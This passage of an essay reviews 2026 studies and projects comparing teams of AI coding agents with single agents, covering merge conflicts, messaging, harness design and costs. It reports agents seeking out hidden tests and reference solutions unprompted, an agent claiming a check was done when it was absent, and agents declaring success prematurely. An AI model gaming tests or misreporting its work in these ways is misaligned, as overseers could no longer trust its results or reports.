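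Researchers can give a single agent and a team the same budget in tokens, money, machine time or number of steps. They can also give both the same elapsed time, which favours the team because two agents working for an hour do two hours' work in total. The more useful comparison for a company depends on whether it cares more about speed or cost.

*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) compares an agent building a repository alone with one that can start helpers, at equal time and at equal cost. In long runs, the team was ahead at equal time, but at equal cost it overtook the single agent only late in the run. If an edit broke code that other parts depended on, the team might not overtake at all. With Claude Opus 5.5, the team scored 81.3 to the single agent's 78.4 on one task and 91.5 to 81.3 on another, at about twice the cost.

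The single agents also tended to stop too soon. On the second of those tasks, a single agent running in OpenAI's Codex finished ahead of its team once the researchers extended its run. Clearing a single agent's context window gave it a faster start, and on one task this closed most of the gap with the team. Helpers begin with fresh context windows, so one agent may be able to get some of the team's advantage for very little money by clearing its own.

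The benefit also varied widely between tasks. On three of them, the team scored 12.6 to 18.6 points higher than the single agent, at 2.6 to 5.2 times the cost. On six others, the main agent started no more than two helpers, and the team's score was within 2 points of the single agent's. On the NL2Repo benchmark, the main agent delegated work every time, but the team averaged 90.5, compared with 94.4 for the single agent.

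### Work that divides and work that doesn't

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Single agents and teams had the same tools and the same maximum number of steps. Some teams had an orchestrator, some had agents that all communicated with each other, and some had both. Others just joined their agents' separate answers together.

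The largest gain came from a financial task that involved no coding. One agent could read regulatory news while another read company filings and a third studied the effects on operations. An orchestrator then combined their findings. These teams scored 63%, compared with 35% for a single agent, a relative gain of 81%.

The largest loss was also outside coding, in a task about making objects in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in place and crafted the wall. A team gave the recipe to one agent and the crafting to another, and had a third check an inventory that all of them could already see. The teams scored 39% to 70% lower than the single agent. In the other two non-coding tasks, web research and office work, the best teams gained 9% and 6%.

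Using teams of agents did little to improve results on software tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair real faults reported on GitHub, single agents solved 52% of the tasks, and every kind of team did 2% to 15% worse. On Terminal-Bench, which covers command-line tasks such as administering systems and training models, teams' results ranged from 2% better to 19% worse than a single agent's.

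Each of these two results comes from only 20 tasks, each attempted by eight models. The smallest loss on SWE-bench was about two attempts out of 160, which could easily be chance. The largest, about 12 attempts, was for agents that never communicated. The study is good evidence against a large benefit from teams on this kind of repair, but weak evidence that well-organised teams do worse than a single agent.

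Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. That figure is less precise than it looks because it is one estimated effect divided by another, and the first, the effect of adding agents, could be zero or negative. Terminal-Bench also doesn't fit the threshold well, since single agents solved only 34% of its tasks and orchestrators still made the results worse.

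The general idea is more convincing than the exact threshold. A strong single agent leaves less for a team to improve, but the threshold comes from models that are more than a year old, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kim and colleagues later gave the published version a title about capable models outgrowing the benefits of collaboration.

### Two features in the same program

A single bug is hard to divide, so it may be an unfair test of a team. For *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 652 tasks that each involve adding two features to an open-source library. The features are compatible but usually involve overlapping code. Two agents each build one feature in a separate copy of the repository, and they can message each other at any time. A program then merges their changes and tests both features. For comparison, one agent builds both features alone.

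Pairs that used GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent. Each agent could take up to 100 actions, so a pair could do more than a single agent, and the limit can't explain the pairs' lower success rate. The gap in success rates was widest on tasks of medium difficulty.

These agents were told that they had a partner, but in a large company, two programmers might send agents into the same code without knowing about each other. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, studied that situation with 155 pairs of requests. In "contradictory" pairs, both requests change the same code, and the changes clash if simply combined, although a careful programmer could satisfy both requests. For example, one request might be to ignore capitalization when sorting a list,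 and the other to sort the same list in descending order. In "complementary" pairs, the two changes have to agree on an interface, such as whether a function returns a list or a dictionary.

The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests, based on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary pairs. Costs are token counts weighted by price, relative to one agent given both requests.

| Arrangement | Contradictory: success | Cost | Complementary: success | Cost |
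|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 1.00 | 86% | 1.00 |
| One agent after the other, in the same files | 54% | 1.18 | 77% | 1.12 |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 | 57% | 1.14 |
| Two at once, aware but unable to communicate | 26% | 1.14 | 60% | 1.21 |
| Two at once, with free messaging | 20% | 1.42 | 63% | 1.43 |
| Two at once, with agreed checkpoints | 22% | 1.63 | 71% | 1.43 |
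| Two at once, each shown both requests | 56% | 2.74 | 83% | 1.31 |

Two agents working one after the other cost about the same as two working at once and did much better, but the second agent has to wait for the first. Six combinations of harness and open-weight model showed the same pattern. On contradictory pairs, they averaged 60% with one agent, 60% when one agent handed off to another, and 19% with two agents working at once.

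Mediratta and colleagues also let the agents use the hidden tests for their own requests. One agent with the tests for both requests satisfied 98% of contradictory pairs, but two agents working at the same time, each with its own tests, satisfied 38%. So agents' inability to do their own part doesn't explain most of the failures.

In 58% of parallel agents' failures on contradictory pairs, both halves passed their own tests but no way of combining them worked. Nearly all of these cases also produced a textual conflict that Git could detect. Complementary pairs produced more behavioural conflicts like the shop's mix-up between pounds and pence, which are harder to detect. In 53% of their failures, the changes merged cleanly and then broke because the agents had chosen different names, inputs or forms of data.

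Both studies used work that overlaps by design. Mediratta and colleagues excluded pairs that a simple merge could solve, and they say their results don't predict how often such conflicts arise in practice. If its agents usually work on unrelated pages, the shop will see far fewer failures than the table suggests.

### What messages change

In *CooperBench*, agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages, which reduced textual conflicts but didn't noticeably raise the success rate. Agents that sent a plan at the start had conflicts in 29% of runs, compared with 52% for the others. Successful agents also mentioned more line numbers and file names. These details keep two agents from editing the same lines, but they don't specify how the program should behave. One pair agreed exactly where each would edit but failed because they never discussed which values their code should use.

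Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs by hand and sorted the causes into three groups:

- Expectation (42%): an agent heard what its partner was doing but worked as if the partner weren't doing it. In one run, both agents had explained their plans, yet the first wrote its code as though the second's wouldn't exist.
- Commitment (32%): an agent didn't do what it had promised. One promised a check at particular lines and later reported it as finished, but the merged program didn't contain it.
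- Communication (26%): the agents never exchanged the information they needed. One asked which approach its partner preferred and got no answer.

The percentages are rough, since they come from 50 runs and depend on the readers' judgement. The setup also made commitments hard to check, because neither agent could see the other's copy of the code. A human programmer who doubts a colleague's report can normally check the colleague's branch.

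The newer agents in Mediratta and colleagues' study talked more sensibly. Opus 4.8 agents discussed the code they shared in 88% of contradictory and 76% of complementary conversations, and most conversations reached a concrete agreement. But a third of the messages went unread, and recipients read only 21% to 23% of all messages before making their first edit. The agents tended to check for messages at the beginning and end of their work, which was too early or too late to help.

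Delivering messages automatically wouldn't be enough to solve this. The *CooperBench* harness put each message into the recipient's next step, but the agents still failed to act on what they had read.

Giving the contested code one owner helped more. When each agent could see both requests, 85% of contradictory conversations named an owner, and runs with a named owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for runs without one. Conflicts fell from 67% of runs to 18%. However, in 15% of conversations one agent did both jobs while the other withdrew, so using a second agent added expense without dividing the work.

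### Claiming files

A harness can also let agents claim files through a tool instead of settling ownership in conversation. Cho and Lee (2026) tested this in *AgentRoom*, mainly by giving agents about ten minutes to build a financial ledger with several currencies, fraud checks and an audit trail. Two agents worked in a shared folder, where software merged their edits much as an online document editor does. They also had tools to claim a file, announce their progress and see what their partner was doing.

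The table gives the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Another copy of Sonnet graded the programs from 0 to 1. Cho and Lee later ran the programs and checked how many of ten basic functions worked.

| Arrangement | Agent time, in seconds | Grade | Working functions, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three stages in sequence, each with its own role | – | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| Two agents in separate folders, combined at the end | 1,077 | 0.46 | 1.0 |
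| One agent | 550 | 0.54 | 3.7 |
| Two agents in a shared folder | 1,201 | 0.58 | 4.9 |
| The same, with instructions to collaborate | – | 0.59 | 4.7 |
| The same, with tools to claim files and announce progress | 1,072 | 0.67 | 5.1 |

The agents in separate folders did worse than one agent, despite using nearly twice the agent time. When the harness combined their folders, one agent's main server file silently overwrote the other's. The full system clearly beat this arrangement at the same cost, so coordination mattered.

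Cho and Lee mainly credit the tools for claiming and announcing, because grades rose most when these were added. The evidence for this is thin. The comparison is between 7 runs and 14, so the rise could be due to chance. Pairs of Haiku, a smaller model, scored 0.66 both with the full system and with only a shared folder. In the check of working functions, sharing a folder accounted for most of the improvement over one agent, and the tools added very little. Runs in which agents wrote to unclaimed files averaged higher grades than the other runs, 0.67 against 0.58. The agents probably gained more from seeing each other's work than from claiming files, which would also help explain why the isolated pairs in *CooperBench* did so badly.

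The pairs were also less likely to give up. Single agents abandoned the ledger after little more than a one-file sketch in 32% of runs across three models, compared with 5% for pairs with the full system. But the single agents had half the computing time. A single agent allowed to start again after giving up would give up twice in only about 10% of runs, assuming independent attempts, so a second attempt would achieve most of the improvement without teamwork.

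### From two agents to sixteen

The average grade for the ledger fell from 0.67 with two agents to 0.55 with three and 0.49 with four, while total computing time kept rising.

*CooperBench* found a similar decline in a small trial of 46 tasks, where success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. If each agent worked on its own feature, as in the main experiment, some decline would be expected because more features had to work. A 69% success rate on two independent features implies about 83% on each, and so about 47% on all four. The actual rate was 30%, which suggests that coordination also got harder.

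In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) studied how communication changes with team size. They gave small Python tasks to teams of up to 16 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents in 1,902 runs, and logged the agents' messages and file use. In one task, each agent held part of a specification, and the team had to assemble it. In another, each agent wrote some steps of a sequential calculation.

The number of messages at first grew almost with the square of the team's size, as the number of possible pairs of agents does. Much of this growth came from a single round of introductions. The number of messages levelled off in the largest teams because agents increasingly sent one message to everybody. The number of pairs is therefore a poor guide to the amount of messaging in a large team.

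In a test with eight agents, four each had one part of a specification and the other four had none. The four without a part sent 62% of all the messages, because they had to ask the others for everything. A company that adds agents faster than it can divide the work will get a lot of these messages.

On the specification task, requiring agents to coordinate through shared files instead of messages cut the text they produced by about 42% in teams of eight, because one agent can write a file once for many to read. The same rule added overhead on the sequential task. Naming one agent as coordinator in its instructions didn't make it the centre of communication or reliably improve success.

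A team of eight agents had to write an eight-step calculation, one step each, and failed in all ten runs. Every time, the problem was whether to round the figures after each step or only at the end. The agents discussed rounding in every run but never agreed, because the decision involved two agents' steps and no agent was responsible for it.

Destefanis and Aste also reran many team configurations with the same instructions and model. The second set of runs closely matched the first on the sequential task, but on the specification task the two sets gave incompatible estimates of how fast messaging grows. A single run can therefore be misleading, especially when agents are free to organise themselves.

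The success rates in this study should be treated with particular caution because agents could access the hidden tests and a reference solution during the main runs, and some read them. In 244 further runs with harmless dummy files in their place, agents went looking for the tests or solution in about four fifths of the runs, although nobody had told them to.

### Ten ways to organise a team

*An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (Ren, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of organising the agents. Its benchmark, MSEval, uses ten web projects from a university software course. The agents build a working site from a list of requirements, then an automatic grader tests it and sends back comments, for up to three rounds.

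None of the ten arrangements uses a single agent. The closest is a pipeline in which an architect, two programmers and a tester work almost entirely in sequence. The table gives the best score out of 100 for one project, a messaging app, and the time and cost of reaching it.

| Arrangement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 91 in 143 minutes, $214 | 92 in 94 minutes, $159 |
| Separate squads for separate features | 97 in 110 minutes, $654 | 91 in 86 minutes, $153 |
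| Project manager oversees the others | 94 in 176 minutes, $834 | 86 in 119 minutes, $274 |
| Agents claim tasks as they go | 85 in 151 minutes, $988 | 87 in 78 minutes, $255 |
| Some agents try to break the others' work | 86 in 192 minutes, $204 | 96 in 74 minutes, $138 |

With Opus 4.8, the squads were faster than the pipeline and scored higher, but cost three times as much. With GPT-5.5, the squads were only eight minutes faster. GPT-5.5 did best with the last arrangement in the table, which was one of the weaker ones for Opus 4.8. There seems to be no single best way to organise a team, even for one project.

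Ren and colleagues conclude that, across the benchmark, structured pipelines reach the highest quality fastest and heavy management makes results worse. On the messaging app, however, a manager helped Opus 4.8 reach its second-highest score, though at nearly four times the cost of the pipeline. Ren and colleagues appear to have run each combination of project, arrangement and model only once. Repeated runs can differ enough that gaps of a few points between arrangements may well be due to chance.

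The rules for sharing information can matter as much as the roles. Xue and colleagues tested their system of declared interfaces with teams of three workers that built whole repositories. It improved the average share of tests passed by 10.6% over a single agent and by 28.2% over a similar team that used free-form messages. If these are relative gains, the free-form team did about 14% worse than one agent, so whether three workers did better than one depended on how the harness handled their agreements.

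### Results by type of work

The table also includes code review, where teams often consist of agents that specialize in different aspects of quality. Li, Dam and Ahmed (2026) found in *When Single Agent Is Enough* that single agents wrote review comments and improved code about as well as such teams, and sometimes better. Their comparison differs from Cognition's, in which a reviewer with a fresh view checks another agent's work.

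| Type of work | Result for several agents | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Financial research in separate parts (not coding) | Up to 81% better | Kim and colleagues |
| Planning where each step depends on the last (not coding) | 39% to 70% worse | Kim and colleagues |
| Repairing one reported fault | 2% to 15% worse | Kim and colleagues |
| Reviewing code | About the same | Li and colleagues |
| Two features in overlapping code | About half the success rate of one agent | Khatua and colleagues |
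| Two separate requests that change the same code | 16% success, against 62% | Mediratta and colleagues |
| Two separate requests that share an interface | 57% success, against 86% | Mediratta and colleagues |
| Building a ledger in ten minutes | Better with a shared folder, worse with separate ones; twice the computing time | Cho and Lee |
| Building a whole repository | From slightly worse to 19 points better, often at two to five times the cost | *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* |

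Large new programs are the most promising coding work for a team, because they have more parts that agents can build separately. Most of the losses relative to a single agent come from changes to existing code in which one agent's choices limit the other's.

### Old failures and new ones

Most of these failures also happen in human teams, where colleagues build the same thing twice, forget promises, leave questions unanswered and assume that somebody else will decide about rounding. In 1975, the computer scientist Fred Brooks argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later, partly because they all need to communicate.

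Diyi Yang, the senior author of *CooperBench*, contrasts agents with people more sharply, saying in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* that "social intelligence – not coding skill – is the key bottleneck". The agents' poor use of messages supports this. But no human pairs attempted the same tasks under the same restrictions, so the study can't show how much better people would have done.

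Mediratta and colleagues found that the second agent in a hand-off overwrote the first agent's edits more often when it could see their history, in 30% of hand-offs compared with 15% without it. With the history, the second agent often treated the earlier work as a failed attempt at its own request, whereas without it, the agent sometimes accepted the same code as part of the program and built on it. This failure looks less human, because a programmer who saw a colleague's name on a recent change would be more likely to ask what it was for.

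Human teams and groups of agents can differ more in their remedies than in their failures. A human team has to divide a large job because one person has limited time, but a single agent can often handle two requests that might conflict if separate agents took them on. Someone has to know that both requests exist, which Mediratta and colleagues consider impractical when thousands of developers send agents into the same codebase.

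## Large projects built by many agents, and how much the model mattered

In the experiments, teams of agents got their best coding results when they built large new programs. In 2026 several developers tried this on a much bigger scale, using agents to build web browsers, a compiler and a database. None compared one agent with many at the same budget, so their projects can't show whether the extra agents were worth the money. But the developers explained why their early designs failed, and some changed only the harness or only the model.

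### Cursor's browser

Wilson Lin, an engineer at the code-editor company Cursor, started in November 2025 with a single agent. He asked Claude Opus 4.5 to plan a web browser and repeatedly told it to "keep going". Lin reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that the model wrote good code in small pieces but lost track of the plan, got stuck on details and stopped to announce success when it was nowhere near finished. OpenAI's newer models followed instructions more closely. With them, the agent could build a simple browser without JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive. A complete browser would have taken one agent far too long, so Lin tried using many.

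In Lin's first design, all the agents had the same role. Each checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, chose a task and recorded its choice there. An agent had to lock the file before writing to it, so that two agents couldn't claim the same task. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents held the lock too long, failed to release it or wrote to the file without it. Twenty agents did about as much work as two or three.

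Lin then removed the lock and made a write fail if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents still chose small, safe changes, and none of them took responsibility for the hard parts of the browser. Agents can still avoid difficult tasks even with a work ledger that prevents two of them from claiming the same one.

Lin went through three more designs:

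1. A planner wrote the plan, an executor led the work and gave tasks to workers, and a judge decided whether to start another round. One agent was now responsible for finishing the plan, but each round had to wait for the slowest worker, and the plan couldn't change in the middle of a round.
2. The executor took over the planning and worked continuously, without a judge. It now had about ten jobs, including research, code review and merging. It began to pause at random, do the workers' tasks itself and declare the project finished too early.
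3. A root planner, which writes no code, divides the project among subplanners, and these can divide their parts again. Each worker does one task in its own copy of the repository and sends a report to the planner that asked for it.

Lin also removed an integrator that had checked and merged everyone's changes, because hundreds of workers were waiting for it. The system let small errors into the shared code. When Lin had required every change to be perfect, a single typo could stop the whole project while many agents rushed to fix it. With the looser rule, errors appeared at a steady rate and other agents soon fixed them. Lin suggests having an agent clean up a separate copy of the code before any release.

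Lin's rule is almost the opposite of Anderson's approach, in which no change merges until the tests pass. Anderson's project merged 81 pull requests a day in April, while Cursor's system peaked at about 1,000 smaller changes an hour. Lin's rule suits an experiment with no users, but the shop couldn't use it for code that goes straight to its customers.

### What the browser could do

The agents that built the browser FastRender ran for about a week without human steering and wrote over a million lines of code. In Willison (2026), *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, Lin estimates that about 2,000 agents were running at the peak. He demonstrated the browser on GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN, which were all usable but slow. JavaScript was off because one of the agents had disabled the browser's unfinished code for running it.

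The January 2026 announcement drew criticism within days. emsh.cat (2026) accused Cursor of implying success without evidence. Willison (2026), in a post also called *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, recounts that the repository's automatic checks were failing and that it had no instructions for building the browser. Cursor soon added instructions, and Willison got the browser to run. He found the result very impressive. Google's home page looked mostly right, apart from a huge plus sign near the search button, and his own blog showed some misplaced quotation marks.

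The agents had also used existing libraries for some parts of the browser, such as the code that arranges boxes on a page, so it arguably wasn't built "from scratch". Lin blamed his instructions, which hadn't specified what the agents must write themselves. The instructions for a later run listed the forbidden libraries.

Oliver Medhurst, a former engineer at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, gave the harshest technical judgement. In The Register's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*, he calls the browser "incredibly bloated" and "not a good browser engine, objectively". Two other browser engines, Ladybird and Servo, do much more with about a million lines each. Fortune (2026) also described the system as buggy, incomplete and expensive. Lin never meant the browser for everyday use, so these criticisms hardly affect his research on coordination, but they do show that a million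 lines of code is a poor measure of what the agents achieved.

A programmer known as embedding-shapes was so annoyed by the publicity around FastRender that they built a rival browser with one agent. Willison (2026) reports in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* that it took three days and 20,000 lines of code, compared with roughly 1.6 million in FastRender. The small browser displays ordinary pages and relies on the operating system for text and images.

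This is the closest single-agent comparison for FastRender, but it isn't a fair one, because a person steered the single agent throughout and the small browser had a much narrower scope. Even so, it shows that producing pages as legible as those in Cursor's demonstration didn't require thousands of agents.

### A C compiler from 16 agents

In February 2026 the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini published a similar experiment in which agents built a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that ran on Claude Opus 4.6 for two weeks. They wrote 100,000 lines of code in nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000.

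The agents had no orchestrator and no way to message each other. To claim a task, an agent added a small text file named after the task to the shared repository. If two agents tried to claim the same task, Git accepted only the first claim, and the other agent had to pick a different task.

This design resembles the one that failed at Cursor, which also had equal agents and locks, but each of Carlini's locks covered a single task, so an agent never had to wait to claim a different one. The tests probably mattered more. At first the compiler failed many separate tests, and each agent could choose one to fix. The tests largely served as a planner, because they divided a hard project into pieces and made it obvious when a piece was finished.

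Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with defined requests and answers, but struggle as long-lived equals with no clear hierarchy. Cursor's first design fits the second description well. Carlini's agents were also equals, but they rarely had to interact.

Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the way the harness reported results. For example, agents have no sense of time and would spend hours running tests, so the harness offered a fast mode that ran only 1% or 10% of them. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could tell if it had broken something. The samples differed between agents, so together they still covered everything.

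The agents stalled when they could no longer divide the work. After the compiler had passed 99% of the test suite, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program. Then they moved on to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which was effectively one huge test. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents were no better than one.

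Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler. The harness compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault lay in the files compiled with the new compiler, and the agent could narrow it down by compiling more of them with GCC. Each agent tested the new compiler on a different set of files and so found different bugs. This worked only because a correct compiler already existed. A company that builds a new kind of product usually has nothing similar to compare it with.

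The finished compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three families of processor. Chris Lattner, who has worked on several well-known compilers, called it a "competent textbook implementation" in a review quoted in Willison's *The Claude C Compiler*. It wasn't ready to replace GCC. The programs it compiled ran less efficiently than those GCC produced with all optimisation switched off. It also still needed GCC for one early step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs, because its own version of that step took up over 60 kilobytes and Linux allows 32. Carlini tried hard to remove several such limitations, but new features and fixes kept breaking what already worked.

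### Later builds with one agent or fixed roles

Another browser project, SWB, produced a more usable program in seven weeks. In *AI is building me a web browser*, Rašić (2026) describes telling Claude only which websites should work and leaving every technical decision to it. At first Claude ran many helper agents in parallel. They edited the same files, used up tokens very quickly and spent much of their time resolving conflicts. After a couple of days, Rašić told Claude to work on one feature at a time, with one agent at a time. Claude still starts helpers, but only to keep the details of a subtask out of the main agent's context window.

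By 20 November 2026 the browser had about 400,000 lines of code and another 500,000 lines of tests. It runs JavaScript, though not well enough for complex web applications, and Rašić uses it regularly for reading. On the BBC's site, all 2,745 page elements were within two pixels of their positions in Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome. Claude used only the spare capacity of a $100-a-month subscription. Rašić estimates the same work would have cost $7,000 to $10,000 at the usual price per token.

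SWB can do more than FastRender could in January, but that doesn't show that one agent works better than thousands. SWB's main model, Claude Opus 5.5, is much newer, and the project had seven weeks instead of one. SWB's own switch from parallel agents to a single agent is better evidence, because the work went from near collapse to steady progress without a new model. But the parallel phase lasted only a couple of days, and Rašić didn't try a better way of dividing the work. The switch moved the project to an earlier stage on Yegge's list, even though the work improved.

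Rašić has never looked at the code and doesn't know Rust, the language Claude chose. Regular use and the comparisons with Chromium are good evidence that the pages look right, but much weaker evidence about whether the browser is secure.

Cockroach Labs, a database company, used agents on a product that its customers rely on. *Five months treating bugs like patients and coding agents like a medical team* (Storm and Shamim, 2026) describes a pipeline with roles named after hospital staff. A "triage nurse" comes before the agents that plan and write a change, "review attendings" check it, and a "discharge nurse" comes at the end. In April, the company added support for IBM's Db2 database to its migration tool in under two days, a change of more than ten thousand lines.

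Over five months, the pipeline processed more than a million lines of code, and the company reverted only seven changes. The number of reverts is more informative than the line count, because a revert means a merged change caused enough trouble for someone to undo it. But it doesn't include mistakes that nobody has noticed or that developers fixed with another change. The figures also don't show how one agent would have done with the same plans, reviews and tests.

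### The same models in a better harness

Cursor published the most useful test of a harness in July 2026. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) compared the company's old and new harnesses on the same task, with the same models and time limit. The agents had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from 835 pages of documentation. A test suite that they didn't know about graded the result.

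Both harnesses used planners and workers. The new one had its own version-control system that immediately showed collisions between agents. It also had measures against "split-brain design", in which two planners independently build the same component in different ways.

| Measure | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Tests passed by the four-hour limit, across four model mixes | 11% to 77% | 73% to 85% |
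| Merge conflicts with Grok 4.5 | Over 70,000 in under two hours | Under 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the most contested file, with Grok 4.5 | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate packages of code, with Grok 4.5 | 54 | 9 |
| Final lines of code, with Fable 5 planning and Composer 2.5 working | 64,305 | 9,908 |
| Final lines of code, with Opus 4.8 planning and Composer 2.5 working | 19,013, passing 97% | 4,645, passing 100% |

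The new harness scored higher with every mix. Grok agents in the old harness submitted changes about 70 times as fast as those in the new one, but most of that activity was agents interfering with each other's work. With Fable 5 as planner, both harnesses eventually passed every test, but the old one needed more than six times as much code.

A good harness seems to have made the choice of model matter much less for quality. In the new harness, the four mixes of models finished within 12 points of each other at the time limit, and all of them later reached 100%. In the old harness, the highest and lowest scores were 66 points apart, although the lowest may be from the Grok run, which Lin stopped early because it was out of control.

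The choice of model still greatly affected cost. A run with GPT-5.5 in every role cost $10,565, compared with $1,339 for a run with Opus 4.8 as the planner and Cursor's cheaper model, Composer 2.5, for the workers. Nearly all the difference came from the workers, which cost $9,373 in the first run and $411 in the second.

These results may not generalise far. Lin seems to have run each combination only once, and Cursor sells both its agent software and Composer. Every planner was a strong model, so the test can't show whether the harness would make up for a weak one. SQLite's code is public, so the models had probably seen it in training. Lin also ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 "on their own", which seems to mean using one model in every role rather than a single agent, but graded those runs only informally.

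The test's most important limitation is that it left out the one model known to fit the harness badly, which makes models look more interchangeable than they are. According to a footnote, Lin had wanted to use the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, but it reacted more strongly than the others to literal and emphasised wording in the instructions and went into "runaway spirals". He had no time to adjust the instructions for it, so he used GPT-5.5.

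### Gas Town and the model that wouldn't stop

Anderson argues that the model is a replaceable part and that the intelligence is in the surrounding system. Cursor's four mixes partly support this, but Yegge's experience with his orchestrator, Gas Town, is evidence against it.

Yegge (2026) reports in *The Shape of Things to Come* that Gas Town worked "brilliantly" with versions of Claude Opus up to 4.6 but failed with 4.7. The new version always had "just two more things" to do. It kept adjusting Gas Town and never started real work. Yegge says Gas Town had other problems too, and that this was the final straw.

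The report is one developer's recollection, with no measurements. It is also hard to judge because Gas Town was the only thing he had built with Gas Town, so adjusting it was part of the job. Still, a newer version of the model did worse in an orchestrator that had suited the older ones. If Yegge is right about the cause, Gas Town depended on its agents stopping at the right point, and nobody had noticed this until the newer model failed to do so.

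Yegge's other example, about ability, is Wyvern, an online game with a very large and neglected codebase that he has worked on and off since 1996. He says that Opus couldn't understand the codebase and still can't, while Claude Fable 5 has cleared more than half of what he calls a 100-year backlog. He doesn't describe testing both models on the same tasks with the same harness, but the word "still" suggests that he has gone back to Opus and seen the difference.

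Carlini's compiler results support the same conclusion. He gave the same project to successive versions of Claude. The early Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux. Carlini doesn't say whether the tests and the harness stayed the same, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the model. Most of it very likely is, because the harness was little more than a loop that started new sessions.

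Yet after Fable 5 arrived, Yegge was running Wyvern on another many-agent harness, Wheelhouse, which he describes as "strangely Gas Town shaped", with many more agents and better organisation. So the better model let him take on a project so large that he expects it to need tens of thousands of sessions, but he still needed a harness to run it.

Wheelhouse works only for Yegge and his game, and he now thinks a harness has to be "chemically bonded" to its application. But Lin says Cursor's design has worked for a browser, mathematical problems and tuning graphics-processor code. They may be describing different parts of a harness. Almost any large project can divide its agents into planners and workers, while checks of whether a change has spoiled a particular game are specific to that game.

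A company can also fit the model to the harness. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes Composer 2.5 as the native model of Cursor's development environment, built on an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Composer's low cost in the SQLite runs may therefore be due partly to the model and partly to the harness, and another company might not get the same value from Composer in its own harness.

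### Taking parts out again

If a harness makes up for a model's weaknesses, a better model should need less of it. An engineer at Anthropic tested this on a harness with three agents: a planner, a generator that wrote the code, and an evaluator that used the finished program and reported faults.

The first comparison used Opus 4.5 and began with a one-sentence request for a program for making retro video games. A single agent produced an application that looked reasonable, but the game didn't respond to the controls. The three agents produced an application with a playable game and a much longer list of features, but it cost more than 20 times as much. A single agent with 20 times the budget might have found the broken controls, so the comparison isn't a fair test of the harness.

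The engineer then tried to simplify the harness. Removing a lot at once made the results worse and left it unclear which parts had mattered. After that, the engineer removed one part at a time. Opus 4.6 came out during the work.

| Part of the harness | Weakness it made up for | What happened with newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing the context window and starting a fresh agent | Sonnet 4.5 hurried to finish as its window filled up | Removed with Opus 4.5 |
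| Building one feature at a time | Opus 4.5 lost coherence on long jobs | Removed with Opus 4.6, which built for over two hours without it |
| An evaluator that checked every feature | The generator missed faults and praised its own work | Moved to the end of the run with Opus 4.6 |
| A planner | The generator started without a specification and built too little | Kept |

With Opus 4.6, the evaluator wasn't worth its cost on work the model could already do reliably, but it still found serious gaps in harder work. In a music program that took about four hours and $124 to build, it reported that the record button didn't record anything and that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline.

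The engineer concluded that each part of a harness reflects an assumption about what the model can't do alone, and that these assumptions go out of date. The evidence is somewhat loose, since the music program was a different task from the game maker and the engineer judged the results by using them. But the changes are specific enough to be convincing. For example, clearing the context window helped one model but was unnecessary with the next.

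Newer harnesses still add such parts. *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026) reports a talk by Clement Pang, who built an orchestrator called Intent. Models often stop early because they treat unfinished work as complete, so Intent gives them a hint whenever a completed task makes another one possible. This makes the model "seem smarter than it is". Pang also warned that such tricks become less useful over time. A hint to keep going would not have helped Opus 4.7 in Gas Town.

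### How the model and the harness combine

Gorman (2026), in *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy*, doubts that a browser that half works means a reliable one is close. To go from 90% to 99% reliability, developers have to remove nine out of every ten remaining failures. Gorman breaks down the reliability of each step in a long run into two chances. C is the chance that the model makes no error, and P is the chance that something catches an error before it spreads. A step goes wrong only if the model makes an error and nothing catches it, so the reliability of a step is

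R = 1 − (1 − C)(1 − P)

If the model gets 98% of steps right and the tests catch 95% of its errors, R is 99.9%, and a run of 1,000 steps has a 37% chance of finishing without an uncaught error. Halving either the model's error rate or the share of errors the tests miss would raise that chance to 61%. On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether the intelligence is in the model or in the system around it, because the two rates multiply.

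The formula also shows how a better model can produce worse results. Suppose a new model gets 99% of steps right, but its errors are unfamiliar and the old tests catch only 80% of them. R falls to 99.8%, and the chance of a clean run falls from 37% to about 14%. Something like this may have happened to Gas Town, where the harness had no way to handle an agent that wouldn't stop.

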